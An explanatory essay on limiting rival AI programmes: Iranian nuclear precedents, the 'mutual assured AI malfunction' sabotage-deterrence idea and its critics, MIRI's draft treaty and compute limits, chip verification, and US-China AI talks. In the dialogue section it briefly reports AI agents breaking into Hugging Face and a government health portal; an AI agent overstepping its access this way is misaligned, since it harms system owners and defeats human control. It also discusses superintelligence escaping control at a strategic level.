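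Iran's opponents have used sabotage, sanctions, an agreement and bombing to limit its nuclear program. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which journalists have traced to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's main uranium plant. Iran replaced them within months and had about 19,000 by 2013. Sanctions achieved more. They cut Iran's oil exports by about half in 2012, and in 2015 Iran agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges and admit more inspectors. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, Iran then exceeded its limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Sabotage had delayed the program by months, and the agreement had delayed it by a few years. China's economy is about forty times the size of Iran's, and other countries could replace Iranian oil far more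 easily than Chinese manufacturing.

The best-known sanctions may be a poor guide to how well sanctions work. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions work mostly as a threat. After Washington made the threat credible in the late 1970s, most countries that depended on the United States didn't start nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that still started one tended to have less to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed. By this reasoning, the threat of losing American trade or technology should work on Malaysia, whose data centres need Nvidia's chips, and perhaps on the Netherlands. It should work badly on China, which began its chip programme long ago and can cut off mineral exports in return.

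These precedents suggest that outsiders can delay a program by a few months to about five years, but none suggests that they can stop a large economy that has already started one. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too short to justify attacking China, but in AI it would be several times the present American lead. Sabotage that only delayed China could still decide who reaches superintelligence first, and that would tempt a government that thought the decisive moment was close.

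### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a standing threat of sabotage more than on any single attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither nuclear superpower dares attack because the other would destroy it in return.

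Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state on its way to superintelligence threatens every other state. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, so its rivals will disrupt this one before it succeeds. A government that knows this has little reason to try, and superintelligence arrives later or not at all. On this account, no treaty is necessary, only a shared understanding of the situation. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists.

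The proposed responses escalate from mild to severe. In the last column of the table, open armed force counts as war.

| Step | What a state does | Short of war? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what its rival is building | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils the rival's work | Yes, at least while it stays secret |
| Overt sabotage | Uses cyberattacks to disable data centres or their power supply | Disputed |
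| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants | No |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens things unrelated to AI | No |

Three conditions have to hold for the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. The first is that each side knows roughly what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a project's code and report only whether it breaks the rules.

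Data centres also have to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They doubt that fortifying would work, because an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still have staff a rival could recruit.

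Finally, the two sides need ways to limit escalation. They should agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should also build large data centres far from cities and avoid attacking those that serve only ordinary customers.

### What critics say, and whether it is still short of war

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) challenges the first condition. Intelligence agencies can count chips and measure electricity use, but neither reliably shows how close a lab is to a breakthrough. An agency could miss a real breakthrough, or mistakenly report one and start a needless conflict. The American record supports this argument. In 1964 the United States misjudged a bomb programme it had photographed from the air for years, and in 2026 analysts still can't estimate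 the number of AI chips in China to within a factor of two.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that deterrence by sabotage is much less clear than the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A vague threshold can still deter, because a government that doesn't know at what point its rival will act has a reason to stay well short of it. But that government can also conclude that its rival doesn't know either, and continue.

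If an attacker sabotages a three-month training run but the chips survive, the lab loses about three months. Sabotage does little after the run is complete, because a finished model is a file that the lab can copy and store anywhere. To stop China, an attacker would have to spoil every serious attempt, year after year, against engineers who learned from each failure, which Stuxnet's makers could not do to Iran.

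The effects of destroying chips would last longer, and trade controls would help by making the chips harder to replace. Suppose the United States and China each lost chips equal to 500,000 H100s. Nvidia makes that much computing power in about eight days. All Chinese chipmakers together would need over five months at their 2026 rate, or longer if the attack also hit the fabs. But destruction on that scale would probably require missiles. Some of the most important Chinese training also happens on rented chips in Malaysia and its neighbours, where an attack would hit a third country and often an American company's property.

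Deterrence by sabotage also depends on whether leaders take superintelligence seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, or they wouldn't be so relaxed about American models being a year or two ahead. If so, Beijing has little reason to sabotage American labs, and it would see American threats against its own labs as plain hostility. American companies have been handing more and more of their research to AI since at least the summer of 2026. By the logic of MAIM, that should alarm Beijing, but China has not publicly threatened to disable their projects, though covert sabotage may have happened.

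The top two steps are plainly war. Whether the middle step is war depends on the damage. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's chief lawyer, said in 2012 that a cyberattack causing death or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. Shutting down a power plant that also serves a hospital might well qualify.

The Iranian case suggests that cyberattacks would not be enough, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would be and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary." Steps clearly short of war mostly cause delay, so stopping China would depend on steps that might amount to war. A threat of war could stop China peacefully if it worked, because it would not have to be carried out, just as nuclear threats have kept the peace between the great powers. But it would be a gamble that Beijing believes the threat and backs down. The United States declined a smaller gamble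 in 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### What a treaty would forbid

The most detailed proposal for an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

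The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require countries to declare and monitor runs above 10²². In 2024, DeepSeek used about three times the upper limit to train V3, the model R1 is built on, so every leading lab in both countries would have to stop training new models of today's size. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a registered site that inspectors can monitor. The draft would also ban research that makes AI much more capable or makes it easier to cheat on the agreement.

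The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. So

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

of work for one chip, or about 29,000 days. Sixteen chips would need five years. A thousand would need a month, so inspectors mainly have to find large groups of chips.

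A treaty of this kind would bind the United States as well, so it would serve a different purpose from export controls, which are meant to deny China something that American companies go on building. Neither country would have superintelligence, and the United States would give up the chance to widen its lead. Someone who fears Chinese dominance might accept these terms, but someone who wants American dominance would not.

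### Checking that nobody cheats

Inspectors would start with the chip factories. Only a few companies can make AI chips, and their factories are very hard to hide, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and follow them to registered data centres, where they could check power use and the kind of work the chips are doing. Intelligence agencies would look for secret sites, and the treaty would protect employees who report violations.

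Existing chips are harder to account for. Smugglers brought in perhaps a fifth of China's roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Beijing may not know where all of those chips are. If 1 percent of the total stayed off the register, those 46,000 H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's limit in about fifteen hours and do almost 600 times that much computation in a year.

A secret site of that size would draw about 65 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place but easier to hide across many. Better tracking of chips would help, and Astral Codex Ten points out that location tags would be a key technology for monitoring a pause and would also make smuggling much easier to stop. A country that wants either strict controls or a treaty therefore has good reason to start tracking chips now.

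Research is the hardest thing to check under a treaty, because a few people working on algorithms leave much less evidence than a data centre. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. The treaty would have to lower its limits repeatedly or stop the research.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason. They say that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", because armies want the dangerous abilities that the treaty would ban. But MIRI's draft would let members act against a country that kept building dangerous AI, so it isn't purely voluntary. And MAIM needs inspections, which governments would have to negotiate. Robert Johnson linked force to agreements in 1964. He thought other countries might accept action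 against China's bomb if China was openly flouting worldwide arms-control agreements, but he expected China to test its bomb before anyone had negotiated them.

### Why Beijing might sign, or refuse

China has a sixteenth of America's compute, so it might want a treaty to stop the race. If AI research becomes automated, the American lead could grow quickly, and a treaty would prevent that. It would also spare China the danger of an American system that nobody controls. PauseAI, a campaign group that Astral Codex Ten quotes, thinks China should want a treaty that reliably stops everyone else.

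Beijing would lose less from a freeze on new models than it might seem to. If Kyle Chan is right that it mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and robots, existing models can do much of that. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest at putting AI to use, above all in manufacturing. Washington might have more reason than Beijing to refuse a freeze, because it would take away America's advantage in models without affecting China's strength in using them.

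But a freeze would keep China in second place. In 1963 China refused to join the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, which would have made it harder for China to get the bomb that its drafters already had. It signed a complete ban in September 1996, less than two months after its last test. This suggests that Beijing accepts limits on a technology once it has what it wants. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports Chris McGuire's view that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Inspectors would also learn a great deal about Chinese fabs that Washington is trying to restrict.

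The United States could offer to lift its export controls in return, but that offer may be losing value. At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials made progress conditional on unwinding the controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times. When the two sides discussed AI safety again in September 2026, the controls didn't come up. Chan says this is because Beijing has grown more confident that it can make its own chips. If he is right, Washington can get more in return for lifting the controls now than it could in five years.

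### The dialogue so far

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They also agreed that AI should remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in their name for the talks, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text.

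The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents count or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Australia said that one had entered a government health portal. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be to count.

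In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be useful practice, since inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous abilities unless both sides agree on how to measure those abilities. But nothing announced so far limits what either country may build, and Washington issued its rule on rented computing power less than a week after Bessent's speech.

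McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Small steps have led to larger ones before, but Washington and Moscow took nine years to get from their hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, to their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. Talks at that pace would finish years too late if AI begins to automate its own development by 2028.
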